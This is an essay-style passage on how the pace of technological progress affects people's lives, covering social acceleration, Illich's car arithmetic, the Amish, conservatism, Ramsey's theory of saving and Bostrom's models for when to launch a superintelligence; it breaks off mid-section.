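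### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some AI safety research also makes AI more capable, so the protective technology and the dangerous one are partly the same thing, unlike seat belts, which do not make cars faster. The standard example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers worked on the method as a way to get AI to do what people want, which also makes a chatbot a much better product.

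*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 essay, criticises two of Christiano's defences of this work. One is that other people would soon have done it anyway, and that safety researchers contribute only a small part of total progress. The essay replies that few people worked at the frontier before ChatGPT, so many obvious ideas could have gone untried for years. It adds that if every safety researcher used this excuse, their contributions would add up. It also argues that small early gains are worse than they look because they compound.

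Readers challenged the last point, and the mathematics is on their side. Suppose that capability grows exponentially at a rate k, and that a discovery suddenly raises it by a fraction s. Every later level of capability, including the dangerous one, then arrives sooner by

time lost = ln(1 + s) / k

If capability doubles every year, a gain of 1% brings the dangerous level forward by about five days, whether that level is two years away or twenty. In the essay's favour, the lead in capability keeps growing, just as an extra $2 billion of investment that grows by 20% a year becomes about $12 billion after ten years. But the whole curve is rising, so the lead in time stays at five days, which makes the discovery what Ord calls an advance.

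A discovery can do more damage if it changes the growth rate, k. ChatGPT, which relied on training with human feedback, drew a lot of money and talent into AI. To the extent that this raised the growth rate, the method contributed to a lasting speed-up, and the five-day estimate is far too low. Whether others would have done the same work, as Christiano claims, matters more here than compounding, because it determines how much of the boom to attribute to safety researchers.

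Christiano's other defence is that holding a method back creates an *overhang*, meaning capability that nobody is using yet. People will then underestimate what AI can do until somebody puts all of that capability to use at once. The essay's reply is that using up an overhang is just another way of making AI more capable. For several years, only a small circle of enthusiasts knew that models do better when asked to write out their reasoning step by step. Once this became widely known, laboratories began training models to do it, and capabilities rose considerably. According to the essay, the years of obscurity had slowed progress, which is desirable if safety research needs the time.

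One reader worked out the conditions under which closing an overhang would clearly help, and they are demanding. Somebody must be almost certain to close it anyway, and closing it early must not attract more investment or lead to further discoveries. Bostrom and Tomasik also distrust the general form of the argument, because people can use it to defend slowing a technology to leave time to think, or speeding it up so that others take the danger seriously while it is still small.

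This means that people cannot sort AI research into safe and dangerous kinds by looking at its purpose. They can still put safety first. Research that advances safety by six months and dangerous capability by five days is worthwhile, although outsiders may find it hard to check such figures.

### Taking the first future available

The pace of progress may itself affect how much choice people have. In an AI Impacts essay that favours care over speed even if AI poses no risk of extinction, Katja Grace suggests that humanity may be on an unusual plateau from which it could climb very different hills. People who want maximum speed are in effect asking for the first hill with a path up it, and there may be much better ones.

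Some readers asked how slowing down would produce a better result. One had studied the history of technology in some depth and had seen no sign of a trade-off between speed and good outcomes. Others answered that the first design is rarely the best, and that slower development leaves more time to compare designs before one becomes permanent. This time might matter more for AI than for earlier inventions, which people could usually correct after release. But a delay might require giving governments powers that are themselves hard to take back, and people disagree about which result is best.

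Barnett and colleagues would say that technology can develop in only one way, since most problems have only one efficient solution. They may be right about aluminium. But democracies and dictatorships have used telephones of much the same design, so even a fixed order of inventions would leave open much of how people live with them. If Grace is right, premise 3 also becomes more accurate the faster people go, because a society in a hurry leaves itself no time to choose among the results.

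### Why one person cannot easily stand still

The woman of fifty does not control research budgets. She might hope to live at her own pace while society speeds up, using the cure and whichever other inventions appeal to her, since many inventions are meant to save time. The German sociologist Rosa (2013), in *What is Social Acceleration?*, explains why they so often fail to do so.

Rosa separates three things that people confuse when they complain that life is getting faster. Technical acceleration means getting a given task done in less time. The acceleration of social change means that jobs, customs and knowledge go out of date sooner. The pace of life is the number of things a person does or experiences in a day, which is different from the pace of progress. By itself, technical acceleration should *slow* the pace of life, since a faster car leaves its driver with more spare time. People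 run short of time only when the amount they do grows faster than the speed at which they do it. A commuter who travels 10 miles at 20 miles an hour needs half an hour. If she doubles her speed but moves three times as far away, she needs 45 minutes.

This does seem to happen. A 1975 American survey of 2,406 people found that those who had dishwashers spent a minute more at home each day than those who didn't, and those with laundry machines four minutes more. The vacuum cleaner saved one minute. Studies also find that car owners use the time they gain to travel further or more often. Zantvoort, discussing Rosa, gives the example of email. Each message takes less time than a letter, but people send so many that they spend more time on email than they did on letters.

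The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares people who had the machines with people who did not. A family with four children is more likely to buy a washing machine and also has more to wash. People can still benefit when the saved time disappears. Someone who spends the same hour on laundry but gets twice as many clean clothes has gained something other than leisure. Rosa's stronger claim is about what happens to people who try to opt out.

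Rosa defines "the present" as the period in which past experience is still a reliable guide to the future, and argues that it is contracting. Radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13 to reach as many viewers, and the internet took about four to reach 50 million connections. Rosa admits that sociologists have no agreed measure of social change, so figures like these are only suggestive. But if skills and contacts do go out of date faster, somebody who drops out for several years may be unable to return. Rosa compares the resulting fear to standing on "slipping slopes" in every part of life (quoted in Carrigan, 2014). Dong, in *Acceleration*, describes the process as self-reinforcing, because new technology makes old habits obsolete, people have to do more to keep up, and so they want more technology that saves time.

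Slowing down selectively is also hard because people's unhurried time depends on others working quickly. A man who wants more time with his family also wants the supermarket cashier and the tax office to be fast, so that he can get home sooner.

Whole societies may face the same trap. Rosa, Dörre and Lessenich (2016), in *Appropriation, Activation and Acceleration*, argue that modern societies need growth and constant innovation just to preserve their existing institutions. If so, a society that had hurried to the stage it wanted could not stop there until it had rebuilt its economy so that jobs and pensions no longer depended on growth.

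### How fast is a car?

In *Energy and Equity*, the social critic Illich (1973) goes further and claims that people who buy speed may get none. He calculated that the typical American man gave his car more than 1,600 hours a year, including time spent driving, sitting in traffic, looking for parking, and working to pay for the car, petrol, insurance, tolls and fines. In return, the man travelled 7,500 miles, or about 4.7 miles an hour, which is not much faster than walking.

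The statistic is striking but probably wrong. Driving 7,500 miles at an average of 25 miles an hour takes 300 hours. That leaves 1,300 of the 1,600 hours, most of which the driver would have to spend earning money for the car. A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, so the car would take more than half his pay.

The transport economist Héran (2014), in *Automobile versus bicyclette. Illich et la vitesse généralisée*, reworks the calculation for France. Illich's friend Jean-Pierre Dupuy had produced French figures from 1967 data that seemed to support the claim. But Dupuy used running costs from a motoring magazine, which assumed that everyone drove a new car. Héran divides what French households actually spend on cars by the distance they travel, which gives costs about a third lower. Héran's formula for overall speed is

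overall speed = 1 / (1/V + k/w)

where V is the average speed on the road, k is now the cost per kilometre for each person carried, and w is the hourly wage. The term 1/V is the time it takes to travel one kilometre, and k/w is the time it takes to earn the money for it. Héran's estimates are:

| | Car, 1967 | Car, 2012 | Bicycle, 1967 | Bicycle, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on the road (km/h) | 30.8 | 40.0 | 14.4 | 15.0 |
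| Hourly wage (2012 euros) | 5.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| Cost per km (2012 euros) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Overall speed (km/h) | 14.4 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 13.0 |

The car was already slightly ahead in 1967, and by 2012 it was far ahead, mainly because wages had risen much more than the cost of driving. Driving faster always raises the overall speed, though by less and less, and never above w/k, which was 52 km/h in 2012. The formula also explains why people with low wages gain least, since the second term is large when w is low. In Dupuy's figures, a farm worker who bought a large Citroën had an overall speed of 4 km/h, compared with 12 km/h on a bicycle. A Paris executive with the same car had an overall speed of 12 km/h.

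So Illich was wrong to say that the typical driver saves no time on a given journey. Héran thinks another of Illich's ideas has lasted better. Illich argued that cars have a *radical monopoly*, meaning that they change the surroundings until people cannot do without them. Once most people drive, shops and hospitals move to where drivers can reach them, and doctors stop making house calls. A person who refuses to buy a car still has to live in a town built for cars, so she is worse off than if nobody had one.

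A whole town has more options, and some cities have kept the car while refusing much of what usually comes with it. Dutch residents, pedestrians and cyclists campaigned together in the 1970s for strict limits on traffic. German cities later extended the idea from single streets to whole districts, where they set a speed limit of 30 km/h. In Berlin, the share of trips made by bicycle rose from 2% in 1974 to 13% in 2008, although other causes may have contributed. Héran observes that these cities have not declined, although standard economic theory predicted they would.

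### What the Amish can refuse

The Amish, a Christian group found mainly in the United States, have gone much further by deciding as communities which technologies to adopt. Church members agree on rules for their own district. Most Amish, for example, will accept a ride in somebody else's car but will not own one. An Amish farmer can reach a church, a school and friends by horse and buggy because the neighbours have given up driving too, whereas a suburban resident who gives it up alone may be unable to get to work. Deciding together therefore removes most of the penalty that Rosa describes for standing still.

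Rosa mentions the Amish of Ohio as an "oasis of deceleration" where time seems to have stood still, and expects such places to come under growing pressure as the world around them speeds up. Both points need qualifying. A community that considers inventions one by one still changes, and the Amish population has grown quickly for decades because families are large and most children stay. But members must accept rules that most people would find intrusive, and those who break them risk losing the community that made the slow life possible.

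Although the Amish choose what to adopt, they have almost no say in what gets invented. They go to hospitals that depend on other people's research. A society made up entirely of Amish communities would probably never find the cure for ageing, so the woman of fifty would need a faster society nearby to find it. She and some like-minded friends might well then accept the cure but refuse, say, implants that connected their brains to computers.

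People cannot refuse every result of progress. A household can choose to live without television, but it cannot opt out of the danger from nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, or a superintelligence that escapes human control. When a technology affects everyone, including people who want nothing to do with it, whoever is able to build it has to make the choice.

Premise 3 is therefore strongest when the next great change would both affect everyone and give its builders a quick advantage. In other cases, people can often separate the results by speeding up protective research, delaying what few people are eager to have, or living among others who have made the same choice. When both conditions hold, the woman would need something close to a worldwide agreement. At double pace, the next great change arrives in year 70, and she wants it no earlier than year 120, so everyone capable of bringing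 it about would have to wait fifty years. Human cloning is the most encouraging precedent, but the world has held back from it for only about one generation, and it offered nobody a quick advantage.

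## Why anyone would want time to live in the world progress has made

A worldwide wait of fifty years is a lot to ask for, so the woman of fifty should be able to say what she wants the extra time for. Premise 1 of the self-defeat argument assumes that people want time in the better world. The formula for lived value counts every year at a stage as equally good without specifying what makes those years good.

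### Finishing things and doing them

At twenty, the philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted above all to reform society. In a low mood, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for happened instantly, which in effect meant imagining progress at infinite speed. He realised that he would not be happy, found nothing in that prospect to look forward to, and had a breakdown.

In *The Midlife Crisis*, Setiya (2014) explains Mill's reaction by distinguishing two kinds of activity. A *telic* activity (from the Greek *telos*, or goal) aims at an end and is over once a person reaches it, such as walking home or finding a cure for ageing. An *atelic* activity, such as going for walks, has no built-in end, so people can stop doing it but can't complete it. Setiya told MIT News, in *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, that people also can't complete "the project of hanging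 out with your friends".

Telic activities can be well worth doing, but Setiya finds something self-destructive in a life that consists mainly of them. Each success removes the thing that gave the person's life purpose, "as if you were to make friends for the sake of saying goodbye". Endless time wouldn't help, because an immortal with only projects would just finish more of them. Setiya recommends caring more about atelic activities, which people don't use up by doing them.

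Curing ageing is a project that researchers will one day finish. Most of the things the woman wants to do afterwards, such as seeing friends and watching her great-grandchildren grow up, are atelic. If she and everyone else treated the world after the cure only as a step towards the next invention, they would repeat Mill's mistake on a larger scale.

This explains why she might want time instead of further achievements, but not why she needs a century. Someone who walks for one hour leaves nothing unfinished by not walking for two. She could also see her friends in almost any world, so she needs another reason to want to stay in this one.

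An enthusiast for speed could reply that making progress is itself a way of living. Setiya, who advises scientists to solve problems partly for the sake of working on them, would agree that it can be. People who love inventing things may lose little when one stage of progress gives way to the next. But someone who enjoys research for its own sake has no special reason to want it to go faster. If machines took over research to speed it up, these people would lose what they enjoyed, like crossword fans who had the answers filled in for them. Most people are not inventors, so they have to adapt to each change without having had the pleasure of making it.

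### Keeping what is already good

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them, which gives people a reason to stay in a particular world. A person may value a thing because of her relationship to it, as with a table that belonged to her grandmother. She may also value it as the particular thing it is, and not just for the amount of good it contains. Cohen briefly adds that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to reshape everything.

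Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains the essay, turns the bias into an inequality. If x is the value of the existing thing, y is the value of its replacement and Δ(x) is the extra weight that the existing thing gets, then people should replace it only if

y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose an old town centre is worth 10 and has an extra weight of 3. The town should refuse a new centre worth 12 but accept one worth 14. Cohen admits that this makes conservatism "an expensive taste", since the town gives up 2 units of value by refusing the first offer. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes him as declining to say how much weight people should give conservatism when it conflicts with other considerations.

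The order of the offers matters too. If the town wrongly accepts the centre worth 12, that centre becomes the existing one and gets extra weight. The town should then refuse the centre worth 14, even though accepting that centre at the start would have been right. Bader finds it strange that the town has no reason to correct its mistake once it has made it. Bader also points out that people should regret the loss of the old centre beforehand but may have no reason to regret it afterwards, when the new one has gained the same kind of extra weight.

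Others doubt that any special bias is necessary. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that history can be part of what makes a thing valuable, so someone who only wants to maximize value could explain many of Cohen's cases. A post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008) suggests that attachment merely distorts our preferences. Few people would swap their family for strangers they would get on with even better, but the post treats this reluctance as a fortunate bias rather than a principle.

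Even if Cohen is right, it is hard to derive a preferred pace of change from his view. His bias is a reason to refuse some replacements altogether. If the same replacements will happen eventually, a slower pace only postpones them. Cohen also gives things certain to exist in the future the same standing as things that exist now, so an inevitable replacement is nothing to regret. Bader asks whether cherishing a thing would at least commit us to delaying its inevitable replacement, and finds no clear answer in Cohen.

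Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, offers an account that fits the question of pace better. People become psychologically attached to things that are part of their lives, and breaking those attachments hurts. The harm therefore depends on how many of these breaks happen in one life. A person who lives for eighty years goes through 0.8 great changes on average if they come a century apart, and 1.6 if they come every fifty years. People might protect themselves by becoming less attached to the world around them, but then they would also get less out of living in it.

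### Living in a world one understands

People also want time at a stage because it takes time to learn how to live there. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) blamed part of the slump of 1930 on technical efficiency rising faster than industry could find new uses for labour. He looked forward to abundance within a century, but dreaded ordinary people having to discard, within a few decades, habits bred into them over countless generations.

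Suppose the woman of fifty needs twenty years to understand the world after the cure, such as what work is worth doing when nobody grows old and how families function with eight living generations. At the normal pace, the stage lasts 100 years and she understands it for 80 of them. At double pace, it lasts 50 years and she understands it for 30. Doubling the pace halves the length of the stage but cuts the time she understands it by more than 60%. If those are the years she values most, the lived-value formula understates what she loses.

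A longer life would make up for some of this. If she lives for 500 years after the cure and later stages are like this one, then at the normal pace she spends 400 of those years in worlds she understands, and at double pace she spends 300. That is a much smaller proportional loss, but it is little comfort if she cares about this world in particular, because a longer life adds stages without making any last longer.

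A faster mind could help her more, because she would experience more in each calendar year. But researchers would presumably have faster minds too, so the next great change would arrive even sooner. She gains only if people who are enjoying the world speed up more than the researchers do.

### What surveys show about living with change

If change makes people unhappy, those who live with more of it should report being less happy in surveys. In *Creative Destruction and Subjective Well-Being* (2016), Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues tested this in 363 American metropolitan areas. Creative destruction is the process by which new firms and products drive out old ones. They measured it by job turnover, the share of jobs that employers create in a year plus the share they eliminate. They combined this with Gallup interviews, conducted between 2008 and 2011, of about 556,000 people aged 18 to 60.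 Gallup asked people to rate their current lives, and the lives they expected to have in five years, on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

The comparison between areas gave these results for people's current position on the ladder:

| Difference between areas | Difference on the ladder |
|---|---|
| Job turnover of 28.3% instead of 23.5%, at equal unemployment | +0.06 |
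| The same, without holding unemployment equal | +0.03, which could be chance |
| Unemployment of 6.7% instead of 9.4% | +0.07 |
| Job creation higher by 1.8 percentage points | +0.10 |
| Job destruction higher by 2.1 percentage points | −0.07 |

The two turnover figures in the first row represent a fairly calm area and a fairly turbulent one. A quarter of areas fall below the lower figure, and a quarter fall above the higher one. With unemployment held equal, people in the turbulent area were slightly more satisfied. But job loss is one of the main ways turnover hurts people, so holding unemployment equal removes part of the harm. Without that adjustment, the study found no clear effect.

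People liked job creation and disliked job destruction, but destruction did about a third less harm in states with noticeably more generous unemployment insurance. In an earlier version of the study, Aghion and colleagues also found that turnover was associated with higher well-being in areas where industries were growing faster. So how people experience upheaval seems to depend a good deal on whether they can expect something better afterwards, and on who supports them financially until then.

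This is weak evidence about the pace of progress. Job turnover measures how quickly employers hire and shed workers, which can happen without any new technology. Most of the results compare different places at the same time, and cities with high turnover may attract people who were more satisfied to begin with. When Aghion and colleagues followed the same areas over time, the link was smaller and less certain. More fundamentally, all 363 areas were at the same technological stage. Their residents used much the same medicines and telephones, and none had to fit two technological eras into the time others had for one.

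Later research confirms that the people who lose from change can lose a lot. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* (2018) reviews this evidence, including German studies that followed the same people for years and found that unemployment lowered their satisfaction. Some of these studies included only workers whose companies had closed, which rules out that they had quit because they were already unhappy.

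Such losses barely show up in national averages. *The Great Recession and subjective well-being* reports that average life satisfaction in Britain fell from 5.24 to 5.18 on a seven-point scale between 2006/07 and 2009/10, while the answers became more spread out. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* (2024) compares several large surveys and finds that life satisfaction fell somewhat in most of them, while answers about worry, sadness and enjoyment in Europe hardly changed. Recessions are not technological progress, but if a financial crisis and a pandemic change the answers so little, these surveys are unlikely to reveal much about whether life is moving too fast.

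In the American data, respondents put themselves at 6.7 on the ladder on average but expected to be at about 8 in five years. Turnover was also more strongly linked to the position they expected than to the one they had, so rapid change may do more for people's hopes than for their present lives.

### Jam tomorrow

Keynes thought that living in hope could become a habit that people never gave up. He called this habit "purposiveness", which meant caring more about the remote results of our actions than about their quality or immediate effects. In his example, the purposive man makes jam but always saves it for tomorrow. He tries to give his acts a kind of immortality by pushing his interest in them further and further into the future.

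To illustrate this, Keynes retells a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno*. A tailor comes to collect two thousand pounds from the Professor, who offers him four thousand if he will wait another year. The tailor agrees, as he evidently has every year before. After the tailor leaves, the Professor explains that he will never have to pay, because it is always worth waiting another year to get twice as much, so the tailor will keep waiting until he dies.

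Keynes nevertheless wanted people to stay purposive for at least another hundred years, until about 2030, when they would have escaped from economic necessity. He expected living standards in the leading countries to be four to eight times higher by then, and suggested that a fifteen-hour week might be enough work for most people. Incomes in rich countries rose roughly that much, but people kept most of their working hours. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls the forecast of an age of leisure badly wrong.

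Keynes had noticed one possible reason. People can satisfy their need for food and shelter, but perhaps never their wish to be better off than others, because the standard rises with everyone's income. Aghion and colleagues found some evidence of this: among people with similar incomes, those in richer areas were slightly less satisfied. If this is why people keep going, reaching a better stage won't make them want to slow down.

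Another possible reason is that they would be bored. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that human life swings between the pain of wanting things and the boredom of having them. Keynes took boredom seriously too, and observed that many of the idle rich, who already had no need to work, had "failed disastrously" to find anything to do.

Mill found a way out by reading Wordsworth. The poems gave him pleasures that did not depend on struggle and that every improvement in human life would make richer. Setiya points out that most people already have some activities like this, although they may treat them as mere relaxation. A slower world would also still have new books, new children and plenty of small inventions between great changes. Some people would find even that too dull, and they have a real interest in speed. But boredom can't justify an ever faster pace for everybody, especially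 since people who are always preparing for the next stage never find out whether the present one would have bored them.

### How much should a family save?

A saver also gives up enjoyment now for a better future, and economists have a precise theory of how much to give up. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if it cares about future enjoyment as much as present enjoyment. He called the highest rate of enjoyment the economy could ever provide "bliss". Saving more brings bliss sooner but leaves less to enjoy until then.

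Ramsey's rule is that the amount people save each year, multiplied by the enjoyment they would get from spending one more pound, should equal the gap between bliss and their present enjoyment. Leaving out the effort of working,

z × u(x) = B − U(x)

where z is yearly saving, x is yearly spending, U(x) is the enjoyment per year from that spending, u(x) is the extra enjoyment from one more pound, and B is bliss.

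Keynes showed Ramsey a short way to prove the rule. Suppose a family that saves £300 a year saves £1 less this year. It gains the enjoyment of an extra pound, u(x), but needs another 1/300 of a year to save the same total, so it reaches every later point on its way to bliss 1/300 of a year late. It therefore swaps 1/300 of a year of bliss for 1/300 of a year of its present life, and loses (B − U(x))/300. The family should save less if the extra pound is worth more than this loss, and save more if it is worth less. At the best level of saving, the gain and the loss are equal, which gives the rule.

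Ramsey illustrated it with invented figures:

| Family spending per year | Enjoyment per year |
|---|---|
| £150 | 2 |
| £200 | 3 |
| £300 | 4 |
| £500 | 5 |
| £1,000 | 6 |
| £2,000 | 7 |
| £5,000 | 8 (bliss) |

With an income of £500, the family should save about £300 and spend £200. That spending gives it 3 units of enjoyment a year, 5 short of bliss. Ramsey estimated that another pound spent at that level would add 1/60 of a unit, so the £300 saved times 1/60 equals the 5-unit shortfall, as the rule requires. He admitted that three-fifths of income is far more than anyone would normally suggest saving.

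The result is so demanding because bliss, once reached, lasts forever. Ramsey also gave later enjoyment the same weight as earlier enjoyment, and called discounting it "ethically indefensible".

#### Where saving resembles speeding up

The family gains B − U(x) by reaching every later stage one year sooner. This has the same form as Ord's formula for the value of a one-year advance when humanity's end date is fixed, final quality minus present quality. In both cases, the worse life is now compared with what it could become, the more people should be willing to give up to get there sooner.

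But the resemblance depends on the good state lasting. Suppose the woman's better world ends with the next great change, and hurrying brings its end forward as much as its beginning. Saving £1 less then delays both by 1/300 of a year, so the family spends just as long there. It also has an extra pound to spend now and slightly longer in its present life. If that life is good and the better world is all the family is saving for, it has no reason to save in order to arrive sooner.

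Savers can also change their minds more easily than civilisation can. Ramsey worked out that someone with a limited lifespan should save less than a community that lasts for ever and, given a long enough life, should save at first and spend freely later, which he called "splashing". The woman of fifty wants civilisation to do something similar by hurrying to the cure and then slowing down. But a saver can stop alone and withdraw the money, whereas civilisation can't get back the years it skipped and can slow down only if a great many people do so together. Ramsey assumed that later generations would keep to the plan.

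### The wine that always improves

Even people who fully intend to stop may never find the right moment. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock invented a puzzle about this, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, so there is a best time to drink it. EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, and the puzzle is when its owner should open the bottle.

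Whatever day she chooses to drink the wine, the next day would be better. If she follows the rule "wait as long as waiting helps", she never drinks it, which is worse than drinking it on any day. The problem remains even if there is a limit to how good the wine can get, because wine that kept getting closer to that limit without reaching it would still be better each day.

A risk of losing the wine does solve the problem. Suppose the wine's quality after t years is t, and the bottle has a 2% chance of breaking each year. Waiting another year then raises the expected quality only if 0.98 × (t + 1) is greater than t, which stops being true in year 49. An owner who might die before opening the bottle has the same reason to set a date.

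A society that plans to slow down once it reaches a good enough world could keep putting it off, like the owner of the wine, because the next stage always looks better. This isn't always a mistake, because people live in every stage they pass through, whereas the owner gets nothing from the wine until she opens it. In the ten-stage example, never lingering gave the highest total when life kept improving until a fixed end date.

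The puzzle matters for things people can get only by staying in one world long enough, such as feeling at home. If it takes twenty years to feel at home in a new world and a new world arrives every fifteen, nobody ever feels at home, however good the worlds become. To avoid this, people have to decide in advance what would be good enough and then stop there, even though the next world looks better.

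### People who cannot wait

Lingering in the present stage of progress appeals most to people whose lives are already good. Someone in severe poverty or constant pain may have nothing there worth staying for, and a slower pace would mean more years of misery. Keynes recognised this, and wrote that it would remain reasonable to work toward future gains for others after it had stopped being reasonable to do so for oneself.

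Much of this misery continues even though the technology to prevent it already exists. Governments could get bed nets, clean water and cheap antibiotics to everyone without bringing the next stage any closer. So someone can want more time in the world progress has made and also want more people to share in it quickly.

That doesn't help a patient whose disease nobody can treat. Her present years may be bad enough that she would gain from hurrying through them, while her healthy neighbour would like the same years to last. Yet both have to live at the same pace. The woman of fifty will be in the patient's position until researchers find the cure, and in the neighbour's afterwards.

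## What delay costs people who are alive now

While researchers look for the cure, about 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. This is the strongest reason for speed, and it does not depend on the distant future. If the woman of fifty dies at 85, a cure in year 40 comes five years too late to save her.

Bostrom has worked out this argument in most detail, for superintelligence. He expects that a superintelligence that shared human aims could find cures for ageing and disease much faster than people can. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on building one, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone now alive will die anyway. He compares building superintelligence to dangerous heart surgery, whereas critics often compare it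 to Russian roulette. A patient who refuses the operation has only a small risk of dying on any given day, but that risk adds up, while the operation may either kill the patient or give them many healthy years.

The calculations take a person-affecting view, whereas Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* used an impersonal one to argue for putting safety far ahead of speed.

### Now or never

The simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

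(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. The launch then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Quality of life afterwards | Highest risk at which the average person gains |
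|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | same as now | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years | twice as good | 98.6% |
| 60 years | same as now | 33.3% |
| 60 years | twice as good | 66.7% |

Even if superintelligence added only twenty years to the average life, people could accept an almost one-in-three risk of dying from it and still live longer on average.

When a forum reader took the 97% figure to mean that a risk that high was acceptable, Bostrom replied that this would be a highly misleading way to put it. The model shows only that life expectancy goes up. It doesn't account for how the gains and losses are distributed, and it values a person's thousandth year of life as much as their coming year. At a 97% risk, everybody would very probably die at once, and the average rises only because people live so long in the remaining 3% of cases.

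The figure also depends on the world after the launch being extremely safe. If that world had a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that killed everyone, life expectancy would be 93 years instead of 1,400, and the highest tolerable risk would fall from 97% to 57%. A yearly danger of that size would not be surprising if a superintelligence rapidly brought about the next few great changes as well as the cure.

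### How long to wait for safety

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die during that year and miss it. Bostrom assumes that research removes a constant fraction g of the remaining risk each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where r = −ln(1 − g)

Suppose the risk is 50% now and research removes 10% of it each year. Bostrom's formulas then give these results:

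| Wait before launch | Chance of living to see the launch | Risk at launch | Expected years of life left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 9.4 years (the best date) | 79% | 19% | 910 |
| 25 years | 54% | 4% | 741 |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.3% | 429 |

Waiting 9.4 years before launching adds about 210 years to life expectancy. After fifty years the launch is very safe, but most of the people it was meant to help are dead.

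The level of risk at which people should launch depends on how fast research is reducing the risk, not on where it started. If research removes half the risk each year, they should wait until it is down to about 3%, which doesn't take long. If research removes only 1% of the risk a year, they should launch at 69%, because waiting longer would achieve so little. The longest waits therefore come when the risk starts very high and falls slowly but steadily. If the risk isn't falling at all, the formula gives 97% again.

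Launching once the risk falls to a fixed level also avoids the trap of the EverBetter Wine. Someone who repeats the calculation every year will not postpone the launch forever, because research eventually brings the risk down to that level.

However, the model exaggerates the risk of dying during a short wait. Bostrom assumes a constant risk of death, which has to be 2.5% a year to give people an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The current rate is lower because most people alive today are not close to death, and their risk rises later. With 0.8% in the formula, people whose research removes 10% of the risk from launching each year should launch when that risk is about 6%, not 19%. But 6% is too low because people get older while they wait, so the right figure is probably in between.

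### Impatience, better lives and the thousandth year

Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time. People may care less about years further away, life after the launch may be better as well as longer, and each extra year may matter less to someone who already has many. The table shows the best delay in several cases, and each column keeps the assumptions of the one before. The last column gives the risk remaining at launch with all three included.

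| Risk now | Risk removed per year | Basic model | Years discounted at 3% | Life also twice as good | Extra years also worth less | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none | none | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years | 18% |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years | 48% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 21% |
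| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4% |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years | 58% |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

Discounting makes people more cautious because most of the years they could gain come later than the years they could lose. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, while the 40 years they already expect are worth 18. In the now-or-never choice, this lowers the highest tolerable risk from 97% to 44%. Discounting one's own later years is easier to defend than discounting the enjoyment of later generations, which Ramsey called indefensible.

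A better life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point. If research removes 10% of the risk each year and people discount at 3%, they should wait whenever the risk is above 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good, because waiting still improves their chance of reaching it. If life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can also switch from favouring delay to favouring an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life to start soon.

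The third complication is that people are cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, on which twice as many years are worth about 1.67 times as much, which is enough to make someone refuse the coin toss. But by itself this lowers the 97% figure only to about 93%, because 1,400 years is so much to gain. Nobody knows whether estimates based on lives of ordinary length are a good guide to how people would value their thousandth year.

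Even so, delays of many decades remain uncommon. The more uncomfortable result, in the last column, is that in several cases people who follow the model would launch a machine with a one-in-five or even one-in-two chance of killing everyone.

### Fast, then pause

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Until somebody can build a superintelligence, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on a superintelligence. Once one exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, which fades as researchers solve the easier problems. In his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

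The first two periods together last 1.3 years and cut the risk roughly in half. Researchers working without the finished system would need nearly 13 years to do the same at 5% a year. It can therefore make sense to build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it widely, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In one scenario, the capability would normally arrive in ten years and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. The model includes all three complications. Bostrom finds these launch dates, counted in years from now:

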